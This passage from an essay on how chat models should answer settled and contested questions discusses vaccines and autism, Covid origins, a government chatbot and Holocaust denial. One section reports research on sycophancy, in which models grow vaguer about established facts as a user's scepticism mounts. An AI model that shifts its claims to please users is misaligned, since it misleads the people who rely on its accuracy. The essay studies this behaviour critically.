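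Part of the explanation may be that many people didn't absorb or believe the message. Only 55% of those who had seen the 90% figure repeated it when asked what share of physicians would recommend the vaccine. The average answer was 74% among everyone who had seen the figure and 66% in the other group. The message seemed to work when Kause and Schmid excluded people who hadn't repeated the figure, but they did this only in the group that saw it. People who accept a figure about physicians probably trust physicians more to begin with, so this comparison can't show that the message helped.

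Rode (2021) finds a similar pattern in research on climate change. Telling people about the scientific consensus usually corrects their idea of what scientists think, but the effect on their own beliefs and support for action is less clear. A developer can still count that correction as a success, because a model should report the evidence on such questions accurately whether or not users change their minds.

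### Do language models give false balance?

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, might lead a chat model into false balance. If raters reward agreement, a model may treat a settled question as open as soon as a user expresses doubt. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Cheon (2026) tested this on three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, using questions about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. Some questions asked about an established fact and others contained a common myth. Cheon added neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical remarks and collected 135,000 answers.

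None of the models shifted towards false balance. On climate change, Llama's rate of phrases asserting the consensus rose from 0.066 after a neutral remark to 0.185 after a strongly sceptical one, while its hedging and its use of phrases that suggest two equal sides barely changed. Qwen became somewhat more assertive but softened its tone, and Mistral hardly changed. Expressions of concern had almost no effect, so Llama and Qwen were responding to scepticism in particular.

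The failures appeared when Cheon changed the subject or extended the conversation. A sceptical remark made Llama rebut climate myths more firmly (+0.133) but vaccine myths less firmly (−0.050). In five-turn conversations with growing scepticism about the climate, Llama's average assertiveness score fell only from 2.63 to 2.54. The drop was small because Llama argued harder against the user's false claims, where its score rose by 0.50, while becoming vaguer about established facts, where it fell by 0.38. Qwen's score fell by 0.22 overall, and Mistral, which had seemed unaffected by scepticism, became more assertive.

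Cheon also tested whether a simple classifier could tell neutral from strongly sceptical prompts using the models' internal activity. It was always right for Llama and Qwen, but only 72% of the time for Mistral. Cheon concludes that Mistral had seemed steady because it barely registered the user's doubt. This is plausible, but the prompts also differed in wording, which the classifier may have detected.

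Llama's stronger assertions are not entirely reassuring either, because the evidence about the climate is the same whoever asks. A model that sounds three times as sure when a user doubts it is still responding to the user. On an open question, the same habit could produce false certainty. Cheon's main results can't show whether it would, because they cover only settled questions. The three models are also very small by current standards, and the long conversations used few questions.

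An audit published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026 gives a worse impression. HealthDay (2026) reports that Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked five chatbots the same 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, and two experts rated the answers. They judged 30% of the 250 answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic, meaning that someone who followed them without professional advice might choose an ineffective treatment or come to harm. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition.

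The raters looked for false balance, and eWeek's *Grok Had Highest Share of ‘Highly Problematic’ Health Answers* quotes the researchers criticizing answers that hedged by treating scientific and unscientific claims as equal. But the 49.6% of answers rated problematic also includes inaccurate and incomplete ones, so the figure doesn't show how common false balance was. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* reports that the answers were consistently confident and contained few caveats. Open-ended questions produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. A question such as which alternative treatments work best for cancer invites a list, and giving one falsely implies that some of them work.

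The researchers wrote their questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, so ordinary users probably got better answers. They also ran the test in February 2025, on models that companies have since replaced with much stronger ones. PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* lists the tested versions as ChatGPT 3.5, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3. The 49.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often current models fail.

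### The origin of Covid-19

Early discussion of Covid-19's origin made the opposite mistake, false certainty. In February 2020, 27 scientists published a statement in *The Lancet* that condemned suggestions of an unnatural origin as conspiracy theories. In March, five scientists wrote in *Nature Medicine* that they did not find any laboratory-based scenario plausible. Many journalists treated the question as settled. *The Washington Post*, for example, described a US senator's suggestion of a link with a laboratory in Wuhan as a debunked conspiracy theory. In February 2021, Facebook added the claim that the virus was man-made to the list of false claims it would remove.

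Opinion shifted that spring without decisive new evidence. In May, 18 scientists argued in *Science* that an accidental laboratory release and natural spillover from animals both remained viable. On 26 May, President Biden announced that he had asked US intelligence agencies to investigate further, and Facebook stopped removing the claim. *The Washington Post* corrected its article, explaining that nobody had determined the virus's origin when the article ran or since.

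Part of the trouble was that people confused the claim that the virus escaped from a laboratory with the claim that it was man-made. A natural virus can also escape if researchers collect it and accidentally become infected. The genetic arguments in *Nature Medicine* were mainly about deliberate engineering and were much weaker against an accident of this kind.

A developer who applied Miller's conditions for trusting a consensus would also have had reasons for caution. Scientists had been gathering evidence for only weeks. Peter Daszak, who helped organise the *Lancet* statement, led an organisation that had funded research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and the statement didn't disclose this. *The Lancet* published a fuller disclosure in June 2021.

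Evidence for a natural origin has grown since then. Many of the earliest known patients lived near the Huanan market in Wuhan, including some with no known connection to it. Swabs from stalls where investigators found the virus also contained genetic material from raccoon dogs, which can catch it. But nobody has found an infected animal from the market, and investigators took the swabs after it had closed, by which time infected people could have spread the virus there. Supporters of the laboratory hypothesis point out that the Wuhan institute studied related bat viruses and that China has withheld records. Nobody has shown that the institute had the virus, or a close enough ancestor, before the outbreak.

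In a survey that the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute published in 2024, 168 experts gave an average probability of 77% to a natural origin for COVID-19 and 21% to a research accident. US intelligence agencies are divided. The CIA came to favour a laboratory origin in January 2025, but with low confidence. In June 2025, an expert group convened by the World Health Organization concluded that the available evidence favoured a spillover from animals, but said it couldn't rule out a laboratory accident without information that China had not supplied.

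Even if the people who called the question settled in 2020 turn out to be right about the virus, the evidence they had did not settle it. The harm from such false certainty is hard to measure because nobody has run experiments on it like those on false balance. Removing posts may have made the mistake harder to discover by removing arguments that could have exposed it. The reversal also gave people who distrust fact-checkers a real mistake to cite, even when the fact-checkers are right.

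### When to state an answer flatly

A developer who wants to avoid both faults has to weigh them against each other. Suppose a model can either state the best-supported answer flatly or present the question as open. Let p be the probability that the answer is right, C the cost of false certainty and F the cost of false balance. The threshold from Rudner's example of the drug and the belt buckles applies here too. A flat answer has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C and an open one has an expected cost of p × F, so the flat answer is better when

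p > C / (C + F)

If the two faults are equally costly, C = F and the threshold is 1/2, so the model should state anything that is more likely true than not. If false certainty is nine times as costly, C = 9F and the threshold is 9F / 10F, or 90%. Antibiotics don't cure colds, and the probability of that is so close to 1 that the model should say so flatly under either assumption. With the survey's 77% for a natural origin of Covid-19, the two assumptions lead to different advice:

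| | Expected cost of a flat answer | Expected cost of presenting it as open | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = F | 0.23F | 0.77F | flat answer |
| C = 9F | 2.07F | 0.77F | open question |

The harm depends on the subject. False balance about a vaccine is especially harmful during an outbreak, when people have to decide quickly. False certainty does more harm when a mistake would be hard to reverse or millions of people would get it from the same model.

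The rule is only as reliable as the estimate of p. In April 2020, a developer might have taken the articles in *The Lancet* and *Nature Medicine* as two strong, independent signs of consensus and put p at 95%. The rule would then have recommended a flat answer even with C = 9F. The rule also leaves out the harm of a flat answer that is correct. A user who is told that the origin is certainly natural is misled about the evidence, even if the origin was natural.

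### Stating a verdict with its confidence

Neither of the rule's two options suits the question of where Covid-19 came from. Stating an animal origin as fact leaves out an alternative that experts gave about a one-in-five chance, and treating the question as open obscures how strongly they favor an animal origin. The model could instead say that the virus probably came from animals, that surveyed experts put the chance of this at roughly three in four, and that missing records from China are one reason for doubt.

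We can measure what this gains by penalising each answer by the square of the distance between the probability it conveys and the truth, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A flat answer counts as conveying a probability of 100%, and an open one 50%. At p = 0.77, an answer that conveys 77% has an expected penalty of 0.77 × 0.23² + 0.23 × 0.77², or about 0.177.

| Way of answering | Expected penalty if p = 0.77 | Expected penalty if p = 0.99 |
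|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.230 | 0.0100 |
| Open | 0.250 | 0.2500 |
| Verdict with its confidence | 0.177 | 0.0099 |

On this measure, conveying the actual probability always does at least as well as conveying any other. It also serves users with different things at stake, which is why Jeffrey wanted scientists to report probabilities. A student writing an essay can describe the origin as probably natural. An official deciding whether to tighten laboratory safety needs to know about the 21%, because precautions can be justified even if an accident isn't the most likely explanation.

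Whether people react badly to uncertainty seems to depend on how it is described. Gustafson and Rice (2019), in *The Effects of Uncertainty Frames in Three Science Communication Topics*, tested four ways of describing it on 2,247 people. Most made no significant difference to people's beliefs or to how credible they found the information, but describing experts as disagreeing sometimes had small negative effects. This is consistent with the experiments on false balance. A model should therefore give the verdict first, then how likely it is to be right and what evidence is missing, without presenting the question as a debate between two experts.

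When an answer is almost certain, it is usually still better to state it without a confidence level. At p = 0.99, stating the confidence lowers the expected penalty by only 0.0001, and people may infer more doubt than the number expresses. Kause and Schmid's participants, shown a figure of 90%, gave 74% on average when asked about it. A user who reads that antibiotics are "99% certain" not to cure a cold might take the remaining 1% as a reason to try them.

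These calculations apply only to the factual part of a question. A model can set out both positions on whether research on dangerous viruses is worth its risks, but it gives false balance if it treats a false claim about how often accidents happen as one of the positions.

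## Which questions about vaccine safety have one correct answer?

People who argue about whether a vaccine is safe are often arguing about several questions at once. A parent who asks a chat model about the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) may want to know any of these:

1. Does MMR cause autism?
2. How often do its known side effects occur?
3. Does the benefit outweigh the risk for my child?
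4. Should the law require vaccination?

Whether the MMR vaccine causes autism and how often it has side effects are factual questions. Whether its benefits outweigh its risks, like whether it is "safe", depends partly on facts and partly on how bad people consider different harms. Whether vaccination should be compulsory is mainly a question of values, although people often support their answers with factual claims.

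### What the autism studies can exclude

The suspicion that the MMR vaccine causes autism began with a 1998 paper on 12 children, which *The Lancet* retracted in 2010. *Measles, Mumps, Rubella Vaccination and Autism* (Hviid and colleagues, 2019) is the largest cohort study of the question, and followed 657,461 children born in Denmark from 1999 to 2010. The researchers used national registers to link each child's vaccinations with any later diagnosis of autism, and found 6,517 diagnoses.

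The researchers compared vaccinated with unvaccinated children, adjusting for age, sex, birth year, other vaccines, autism in siblings and other risk factors. The hazard ratio was 0.93, meaning that vaccinated children were diagnosed with autism at 93% of the rate of unvaccinated children. The 95% confidence interval was 0.85 to 1.02, so the data are consistent with anything from a 15% lower rate to a 2% higher one. About 1% of the children were diagnosed, so a 2% higher rate would mean roughly one extra case for every 5,000 children.

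"No evidence of a link" can mean that nobody has looked properly, or that researchers have looked hard and found nothing. A study of 500 Danish children would have included about five autism diagnoses, so finding no link would mean very little. But if MMR really raised the rate of autism by 10%, fewer than one in 5,000 studies like that of Hviid and colleagues would produce a hazard ratio as low as 0.93 by chance.

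The average could still hide an effect on a few children. If MMR doubled the autism rate in 1% of children and had no effect on the rest, the overall ratio would be 1.01, which is inside the interval. The researchers therefore looked separately at children with autistic siblings and children with other risk factors, and found no consistent increase. Nobody can check every possible small group. Alison Singer, president of the Autism Science Foundation, told CNN that no study can show that one thing does not cause another. She is right that studies cannot rule out every effect, however small, but they can show that any effect would have to be too small to explain the rise in autism diagnoses since the 1980s.

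Suspicion has since moved to other vaccines and ingredients, including the aluminium salts that make some vaccines work better. *Aluminum-Adsorbed Vaccines and Chronic Diseases in Childhood* (Andersson et al., 2025) covered 1,224,176 Danish children and 50 conditions. For each extra milligram of aluminium received from vaccines by the age of two, the hazard ratio for neurodevelopmental disorders, including autism, was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.90 to 0.97). For most individual conditions, the results excluded an increase in risk of more than 10% or 30%, depending on the condition.

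The whole interval for neurodevelopmental disorders lies below 1, but aluminium probably doesn't protect children. A more likely explanation is that parents sometimes delay vaccines when a child already seems unwell or slow to develop. This bias could also hide a small harm, so it is safer to conclude that these studies rule out large and moderate effects than to insist on the exact 2% limit for MMR.

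On its web page *Autism and Vaccines*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) highlights a result from the aluminium study's supplement: among children born from 2007 to 2018, each extra milligram of aluminium was associated with a 67% higher risk of Asperger's syndrome. But if aluminium had no effect on any of 50 conditions, about one would still show a statistically significant increase by chance, and dividing the children by year of birth makes such chance results more likely. The result might justify another study, but it is weak evidence of harm, given that neurodevelopmental disorders as a whole were no more common among children who received more aluminium.

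The evidence on infant vaccines is also less direct than the evidence on MMR. Few Danish children received no aluminium, so Andersson and colleagues mainly compared smaller doses with larger ones. Unlike the United States, Denmark doesn't give every newborn a hepatitis B vaccine. A model can state flatly that MMR does not cause autism. When asked about a less-studied vaccine, it should say that there is no good evidence that any childhood vaccine causes autism, and describe what studies of that vaccine or its ingredients found. Gaps in the research don't make the chance of a link anywhere near 50%, especially when people have suspected a new ingredient each time researchers tested the old one.

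### Harms that vaccines do cause

MMR can cause a sore arm, a fever or a mild rash. Young children have a seizure brought on by fever after roughly one in 3,000 to 4,000 doses. These seizures are frightening but rarely do lasting damage. Denying these side effects would be as wrong as claiming that MMR causes autism.

The mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 cause a more serious harm, myocarditis, which is inflammation of the heart muscle. *Myocarditis Cases Reported After mRNA-Based COVID-19 Vaccination in the US* (Oster et al., 2022) counted cases that began within a week of vaccination. Among boys aged 16 and 17, it found 105.9 cases per million second doses of the Pfizer vaccine, or about one in 9,400, compared with about 1.3 per million expected without the vaccine. Most patients under 30 had recovered from their symptoms when they left hospital. The true rate may be higher, because the study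 relied on a reporting system that can miss cases.

US officials gave reassurance about myocarditis too early. In late April 2021, the CDC's director said the agency had looked for a sign of myocarditis and not seen one, although Israel was already investigating cases. Two months later, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) added a myocarditis warning to the vaccines.

"How often does the vaccine cause myocarditis?" has one correct answer only once someone specifies the vaccine, the dose and the recipients. In 2025, the FDA estimated that the 2023–24 vaccines led to about 27 cases of inflammation of the heart muscle or its lining per million doses among males aged 12 to 24, and about eight per million among everyone aged six months to 64 years. Giving the second figure to the parents of a teenage boy would mislead them, even though it is accurate.

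Some raters may mark down an answer that mentions myocarditis because they fear it will discourage vaccination. If the answer gives the correct rate for the group it describes, a developer has the same reason to override these raters as to override those who believe vaccines cause autism.

### Whether the benefit outweighs the risk

Suppose an unvaccinated child has a 2% chance of catching measles while growing up. In the United States, about one in five unvaccinated people with measles are hospitalized, and one to three of every 1,000 children who catch it die. Among 100,000 unvaccinated children, there would be 2,000 cases, about 400 hospital stays and two to six deaths. Two doses of MMR would prevent about 97% of these. Vaccinating all 100,000 children would cause about 25 to 33 seizures.

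Even without counting deaths, the MMR vaccine would look like a bad choice only to a parent who considered one seizure worse than about a dozen hospital stays. The claim that the benefit outweighs the risk contains a value judgment, but it holds under almost any values that parents have. A developer can therefore treat it as correct for a healthy child, though the opposite is usually correct for a child with a severely weakened immune system, because MMR contains live, weakened viruses.

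The comparison is closer if measles is rare. With a 0.1% chance of infection, vaccinating 100,000 children would prevent about 19 hospital stays, fewer than the number of seizures it would cause. Most parents would probably still prefer the vaccine, because a hospital stay with measles is usually much worse than a brief seizure, but the answer depends more on that judgment. The chance of infection stays low only if other families continue to vaccinate.

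The benefits and risks of Covid boosters are even more closely balanced for healthy teenage boys. Most have already had the disease, so the benefit is smaller, and their risk of myocarditis is higher than other people's. Britain no longer offers these boosters to healthy teenagers. A rater may know all the relevant figures and still decline a booster, but declining because vaccines "alter DNA" is a factual mistake.

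### When the official page changed

A developer could have avoided these difficulties on autism by having the model follow official sources, but only until 19 November 2025. Before then, the CDC wrote that studies had shown "no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism spectrum disorder", as Good Morning America reported. The CDC now calls the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim", arguing that research has not ruled out a link with the vaccines babies receive.

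Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who has long questioned vaccines, ordered the change, according to CBS News' *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*. When an official tells an agency what to publish, the agency's agreement is not further evidence that the official is right. The CDC also had a political reason for keeping the heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism", which in April 2026 still stood above text that disputed it. In a footnote, the CDC said it had kept the heading under an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee. The CDC revised the page in July, but Funk (2026), in *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement*, reports that the page still calls the claim not evidence-based.

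The arguments on the page vary in quality. The CDC is right that earlier reviews found too little evidence to accept or reject a link between autism and the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. It also points out that autism diagnoses have risen along with the number of infant vaccines, but doctors have also become readier to diagnose autism. The CDC complains that the MMR studies fail to account for vulnerable subgroups, but it overlooks the subgroups that Hviid and colleagues tested. It acknowledges that reviews found strong evidence of no association between MMR and autism, but only further down the page and not in the key points at the top.

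Whether the CDC currently recommends the hepatitis B vaccine for every newborn is a question of fact, but whether every newborn should get it depends partly on how much effort and intervention a small reduction in risk is worth. Babies who catch hepatitis B at birth usually carry it for life, and it can later cause liver cancer. Vaccinating every newborn protects babies whose mothers' infections went undetected, but some countries with little hepatitis B vaccinate only the babies of infected mothers.

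The answer changed twice within months:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | Kennedy dismisses all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee and then appoints replacements |
| December 2025 | The new committee votes 8 to 3 to end the recommendation for every newborn, and the CDC drops it |
| January 2026 | The CDC cuts the number of vaccines it recommends for all children |
| 16 March 2026 | A federal judge, Brian Murphy, blocks the new appointments, the committee's votes and the January cuts |

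Murphy's order restored the recommendation for every newborn. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that Murphy found Kennedy had broken a law requiring balanced advisory panels and had picked "distinctly unqualified" people. Murphy ruled on how Kennedy had chosen the committee, not on whether the vaccine's benefit at birth outweighs its risk.

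### What America.gov answered

On 29 September 2026, the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot billed as answering "only from official government sources". It runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok and draws on about 29,000 government websites. The physician Céline Gounder sent it 37 questions for CBS News. Many of its answers were good. It told a user with chest pain and a numb arm to call emergency services, and correctly said that raw milk is no healthier than pasteurised milk.

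When asked whether vaccines cause autism, the AI quoted two CDC pages that contradict each other and added that it could not verify "a single federal conclusion that covers every vaccine". This described the government websites accurately, but it was false balance as an answer to a parent's question, because the page had changed and the evidence had not.

Gounder also asked in three ways about hepatitis B vaccination for newborns. Each time, the chatbot relied on the December 2025 documents, which had dropped the recommendation to vaccinate every newborn, and it left out the court order that had restored the recommendation. When she asked how it chose between sources, it answered that it looked first to the agency that runs a programme and then to "the most recent official source".

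Choosing the newest agency page is reliable only if agencies update their pages whenever the evidence or policy changes, and if the newest page is still in force. Murphy suspended the December policy through a court order, not a new CDC fact sheet. His order was also an official source, three months newer than the documents the chatbot chose. If the chatbot had included court orders, choosing the newest source would have given the right answer about hepatitis B.

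Including court orders wouldn't have helped with the question about autism, because the CDC's newest page on the subject did state its current position, and that position was misleading. A model should check which decision is legally in force when it is asked what a government recommends, but it should rely on studies and on agreement among experts who reached their views independently when it is asked what a vaccine does.

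The legal position could change again. Raymond reports that the government appealed only the block on 13 committee appointments, not the rulings on hepatitis B and the childhood schedule. Winning the appeal therefore wouldn't by itself end the recommendation for newborns, although a new committee could vote on it again. The appeals court heard the case on 6 October 2026. At the end of that month, the court had not ruled and the health department was seeking new committee members, according to *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers* in The Defender. The Defender is published by an anti-vaccine campaign group that is trying to join the lawsuit.

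President Trump added to the confusion on 10 August by signing an order favouring a shorter childhood vaccine schedule and separate vaccines for measles, mumps and rubella. An infectious disease physician explains in Homeland Security Newswire's *Executive Order on Vaccines Bypasses an Evidence‑Based Process* that such an order cannot by itself change which vaccines are recommended or required. The separate vaccines aren't available in the United States. Spacing out injections would also leave children unprotected for longer, as public health experts warn in Associated Press' *Trump signs order calling for spacing out childhood vaccines* (2026).

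On autism, ordinary raters might have given a developer a more accurate answer than the CDC's page did. That August, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,904 US adults which of two statements was closer to their view. International Business Times Australia's *Most Americans Reject Vaccine-Autism Link, New Poll Finds* reports that 55% chose the paediatricians' statement that studies have repeatedly found no credible link, 18% chose the CDC's new wording, and the rest were unsure.

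### Do chatbots spread vaccine myths?

In May 2026, the health research organisation KFF (2026) polled 2,480 US adults about vaccine myths. Among those who used AI for health advice at least weekly, 35% thought it probably or definitely true that MMR "had been proven" to cause autism, compared with 20% of those who never did. The difference remained after KFF accounted for factors such as age, race and ethnicity, education and party. The gap was wider for social media, with 37% of weekly users thinking the claim probably or definitely true, compared with 16% of people who never used it for health.

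The poll doesn't show that chatbots taught anyone the myth. KFF questioned people only once, so it can't tell whether they believed the myth before they started using chatbots, and it didn't record what the chatbots had answered. Distrust of doctors could explain both the belief and the chatbot use. Suppose 40% of people who distrust doctors believe the myth and 15% of other people do, whatever technology they use. If 80% of weekly AI users distrust doctors but only 20% of non-users do, then 35% of weekly users and 20% of non-users would believe the myth, even if no chatbot had changed anyone's mind.

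Those shares are invented, but KFF's *People Without a Trusted Health Care Provider* (2026) did find a link of this kind. Among adults who had no doctor or other provider they trusted, 39% believed the myth, compared with 24% of those who had one. KFF doesn't list having a trusted provider among the factors accounted for in the comparison of AI users.

An experiment can test causation by randomly assigning who talks to a chatbot. TechTarget's *As vaccine hesitancy grows, can AI chatbots provide public health info?* describes one from the University of Pennsylvania, in which a chatbot built on GPT-4o discussed the HPV vaccine with parents. Talking to it for a few minutes raised their intention to vaccinate about as much as standard written materials did, but after 45 days the written materials had the stronger effect. The researchers built the chatbot to inform people about the vaccine, so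 the result doesn't show what happens when a sceptical parent questions an ordinary chatbot.

Another group at the same university tried that informally. *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (Ross, October 2026) reported that ChatGPT recommended MMR and said the best evidence shows that the vaccine does not cause autism. ChatGPT also resisted attempts to enlist it against the vaccine. When asked what to tell a doctor in support of refusing, it suggested bringing the child's medical history and offered to help write questions about specific worries. It did find a Philadelphia practice that accepts unvaccinated children, so it didn't withhold lawful options from a parent who disagreed with its advice.

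ChatGPT gave a less satisfactory answer when asked for key papers on the health risks of MMR. It promised to separate papers on real side effects from retracted or contradicted ones, then listed none. Papers on fever and seizures after MMR exist, and a parent who asks for them should get them. Ross doesn't say how many times the questions were repeated or how the answers were scored, so the test can't show how often ChatGPT answers well. It does show that a chatbot can give a direct answer about autism while the CDC's page doesn't.

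### Should vaccination be compulsory?

Much of the question of whether to make vaccination compulsory is factual. If one person with measles would infect R others in a population with no immunity, the disease stops spreading once a fraction 1 − 1/R of the population is immune. R is usually estimated at 12 to 18 for measles, so 92% to 94% of people must be immune. Two doses protect about 97% of the people who get them, so roughly 95% to 97% of the population needs both doses to reach that level.

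Legal requirements can help reach that level. After California ended exemptions for personal beliefs, the share of children starting school with all their required vaccines rose from 92.8% to 95.6% in a year, though part of the rise came from stricter checks on children with incomplete records. In his August order, Trump objects that most comparable countries keep vaccination rates high through trust and education. That claim can also be checked, and the evidence is mixed, since France and Italy require ten or more childhood vaccines.

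These figures don't determine whether a state may keep an unvaccinated child out of school. *New U.S. "Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations"*, the text of the order as archived by therandomarchivist, defends parental choice on grounds of personal autonomy and informed consent. Supporters of requirements reply that one family's choice can expose others to infection, such as a baby too young for MMR or a child with leukaemia who can't have it. Two raters can accept every figure above and still disagree about which consideration matters more. But a rater who opposes requirements because they believe MMR causes autism is wrong about a fact. A model should correct that belief without telling the rater to support requirements, since there are other reasons to oppose them.

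Suppose the parent of a healthy one-year-old in the United States asks whether MMR is safe and whether schools should require it. A good answer might read:

> MMR does not cause autism. A study of more than 650,000 Danish children found no higher rate of autism among those who had the vaccine. The vaccine can cause a sore arm, a fever or a mild rash, and about one dose in 3,000 to 4,000 leads to a seizure with fever, which rarely does lasting harm. Measles is far more dangerous. About one in five unvaccinated people who catch it in the US go to hospital, and it kills one to three of every 1,000 children who get it. For a healthy one-year-old, the benefit of the vaccine clearly outweighs the risk. It's a good idea to talk to your doctor first if your child has a weakened immune system or has had a severe allergic reaction. Whether schools should require the vaccine is a separate question.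 Around 95% of people need to be vaccinated to stop measles spreading, and requirements can raise vaccination rates. Some people think that protecting children who can't have the vaccine justifies a requirement. Others accept the same facts but think parents should decide.

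## Which questions about historical atrocities have one correct answer?

A user who asks a chat model whether a massacre happened or how many people died is asking a factual question, although the records may be too poor to give an exact number. Historians can't repeat the events of 1915 or 1942 the way researchers can repeat a vaccine study, so they rely on surviving documents, buildings and graves, and on the accounts of people who were there. Whether the killings meet the legal definition of genocide depends on that definition as well as on the facts. How people should judge and remember them is mainly a question of values.

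### How different kinds of evidence converge

Nazi Germany and its collaborators murdered about six million Jews, around a million of them at Auschwitz. The British writer David Irving repeatedly claimed that Auschwitz had no gas chambers for killing people. In 1996, he sued the American historian Deborah Lipstadt and her publisher, Penguin, because she had called him a Holocaust denier who distorted evidence. English law required Lipstadt and Penguin to prove that her description was true. In *Irving v. Penguin Books Limited* (2000), the High Court judge Charles Gray stressed that deciding what happened under the Nazis was a task for historians and not for him. But he had to examine how strong the evidence was in order to assess Irving's work.

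The historian Robert Jan van Pelt told the court that several kinds of evidence about Auschwitz converge on the same conclusion. Gray accepted that most of them had weaknesses. Few wartime documents refer clearly to gassing, the photographs are hard to interpret, and some witnesses exaggerated or got details wrong. But the evidence fitted together. In late 1942, the camp's architects redesigned one crematorium so that living people could walk down into it, and removed the slide for corpses. In January 1943, a camp doctor asked for an undressing room, which corpses would not need. That March, an official urgently ordered a gas-tight door with a spy-hole. A surviving prisoner, Henryk Tauber, described the gas chamber in detail, and his account matched other witnesses' accounts and another prisoner's drawings.

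A simple calculation shows why a denier achieves little by finding fault with one item of evidence at a time. Suppose a reader starts out thinking it 50% likely that the Nazis gassed people at Auschwitz, then considers four kinds of evidence: documents, building plans, witness accounts and chemical tests. Suppose also that each kind is three times as likely to turn up if the gassings happened as if they didn't. One kind alone raises the probability to only 75%. If the four are independent, their ratios multiply to 3⁴, or 81 to 1, and the probability rises to 98.8%. If the reader then rejects all the documents as forgeries, the odds are still 27 to 1, a probability of 96.4%. The ratio of three is invented, and it is much too low for the real evidence.

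Showing that the evidence isn't independent would be more damaging. If all four kinds came from one source, the reader would have to count them once and go back to 75%. Irving made this kind of argument when he suggested that witnesses had repeated and embellished one another's stories. Gray found no evidence that they had, and copying among survivors after the war couldn't explain what camp officials wrote in 1943.

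Irving had first based his denial on a report by Fred Leuchter, who designed execution equipment and had found little cyanide in samples from the gas chamber walls. Leuchter assumed that killing people takes a higher concentration of cyanide than fumigating clothes, but it takes one 22 times lower. Irving conceded this in court. He also pointed out that the camp's death registers record no gassings. But the camp registered only the prisoners it admitted, and guards sent most victims straight from the trains to the gas chambers. Gray concluded that no fair-minded historian would seriously doubt that the gas chambers at Auschwitz killed hundreds of thousands of Jews.

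A developer should therefore override raters who prefer an answer that treats the gas chambers as an open question. Historians still debate other questions about the Holocaust, such as when in 1941 the Nazi leaders decided to kill all of Europe's Jews. Gray noted that questioning aspects of the Holocaust doesn't by itself make someone a denier.

### Errors that all favour one side

To win, Lipstadt had to show that Irving was wrong and that he had distorted the evidence deliberately. Gray observed that all historians make mistakes, and thought that some of Irving's might look like simple slips, such as misreading the German word *haben* ("have") as *Juden* ("Jews") in a log of telephone calls. But the vast majority of Irving's errors made Hitler look better, and Gray found none that made him look worse. Gray wouldn't have expected honest mistakes to be so consistent.

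If a historian makes ten independent errors, each equally likely to help or harm Hitler's reputation, all ten will help it only about once in 1,000 times. The pattern is therefore strong evidence against carelessness. It is weaker evidence against sincere bias. If an honest admirer of Hitler had an 80% chance of erring in his favour each time, ten errors would all favour him about 11% of the time. The search could also have skewed the pattern, because the historians Penguin paid to examine Irving's work were looking for distortions that helped Hitler. Irving could have answered by pointing to mistakes that harmed Hitler, but Gray saw none.

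Gray therefore looked for other signs of dishonesty. Irving dismissed a letter about how many bodies the Auschwitz ovens could burn as a forgery, with little reason, yet he kept relying on a document about deaths in the Dresden bombing as evidence mounted that it was forged. He distrusted Auschwitz survivors but readily believed Hitler's former staff. When asked why he had left out a witness's testimony from Hitler's 1924 trial, he replied that it was too long, though it was no more than five pages long. Under questioning, he gave up several of his main claims and later tried to withdraw some of these concessions. Gray also inferred a political motive from Irving's antisemitic speeches and links with neo-Nazis. He concluded that most of the falsification was deliberate and ruled for Lipstadt.

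A developer can correct a false label without proving that the rater was dishonest, because the label is wrong whatever the rater's motive. The direction of a rater's errors is more useful for deciding how far to trust their unchecked labels.

Gray compared Irving with an imaginary "objective historian", a standard that had no precedent in law. In Schneider (2001), in *Past Imperfect*, the legal scholar Wendie Schneider proposes calling this person a "conscientious historian". Schneider draws seven duties from the judgment and from a report by the historian Richard Evans, an expert witness for Lipstadt:

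1. Treat sources with suitable caution.
2. Consider contrary evidence properly before dismissing it.
3. Treat evidence even-handedly, without cherry-picking.
4. Make clear what is speculation.
5. Don't mistranslate documents or mislead readers by omitting parts of them.
6. Check whether all accounts are authentic, not just the unwelcome ones.
7. Take the motives of historical figures into account.

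These duties concern how someone reached a conclusion, so a developer could use them to assess a source or a rater's written reasons. Highly respected publishers had issued many of Irving's books, and reviewers had praised them. Checking the books against these duties would have exposed problems that those credentials hid. But a reader can't tell from a book alone whether its author mistranslated a document. Penguin spent £2.5 million on the research, so a developer will usually have to rely on historians who have already done such checks.

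### Honest death tolls and denial

Japanese troops captured Nanjing, then the capital of China, in December 1937. Over the following weeks, they murdered large numbers of civilians and captured soldiers. Estimates of the number killed vary widely.

| Source | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|
| War crimes tribunal in Nanjing, 1947, and the Chinese government | more than 300,000 |
| War crimes tribunal in Tokyo, 1948 | more than 200,000 |
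| Tokushi Kasahara, historian | well over 100,000, perhaps 200,000 or more |
| Ikuhiko Hata, historian | about 40,000 |
| Deniers | few or none |

Historians' death tolls for the Nanjing Massacre differ partly because they count different things. Kasahara includes the rural counties around the city. About three-quarters of Hata's total are soldiers whom the Japanese killed after capturing them, so a count of civilians alone would be much lower. The question of how many people died has one correct answer only for a specified area, period and group of victims.

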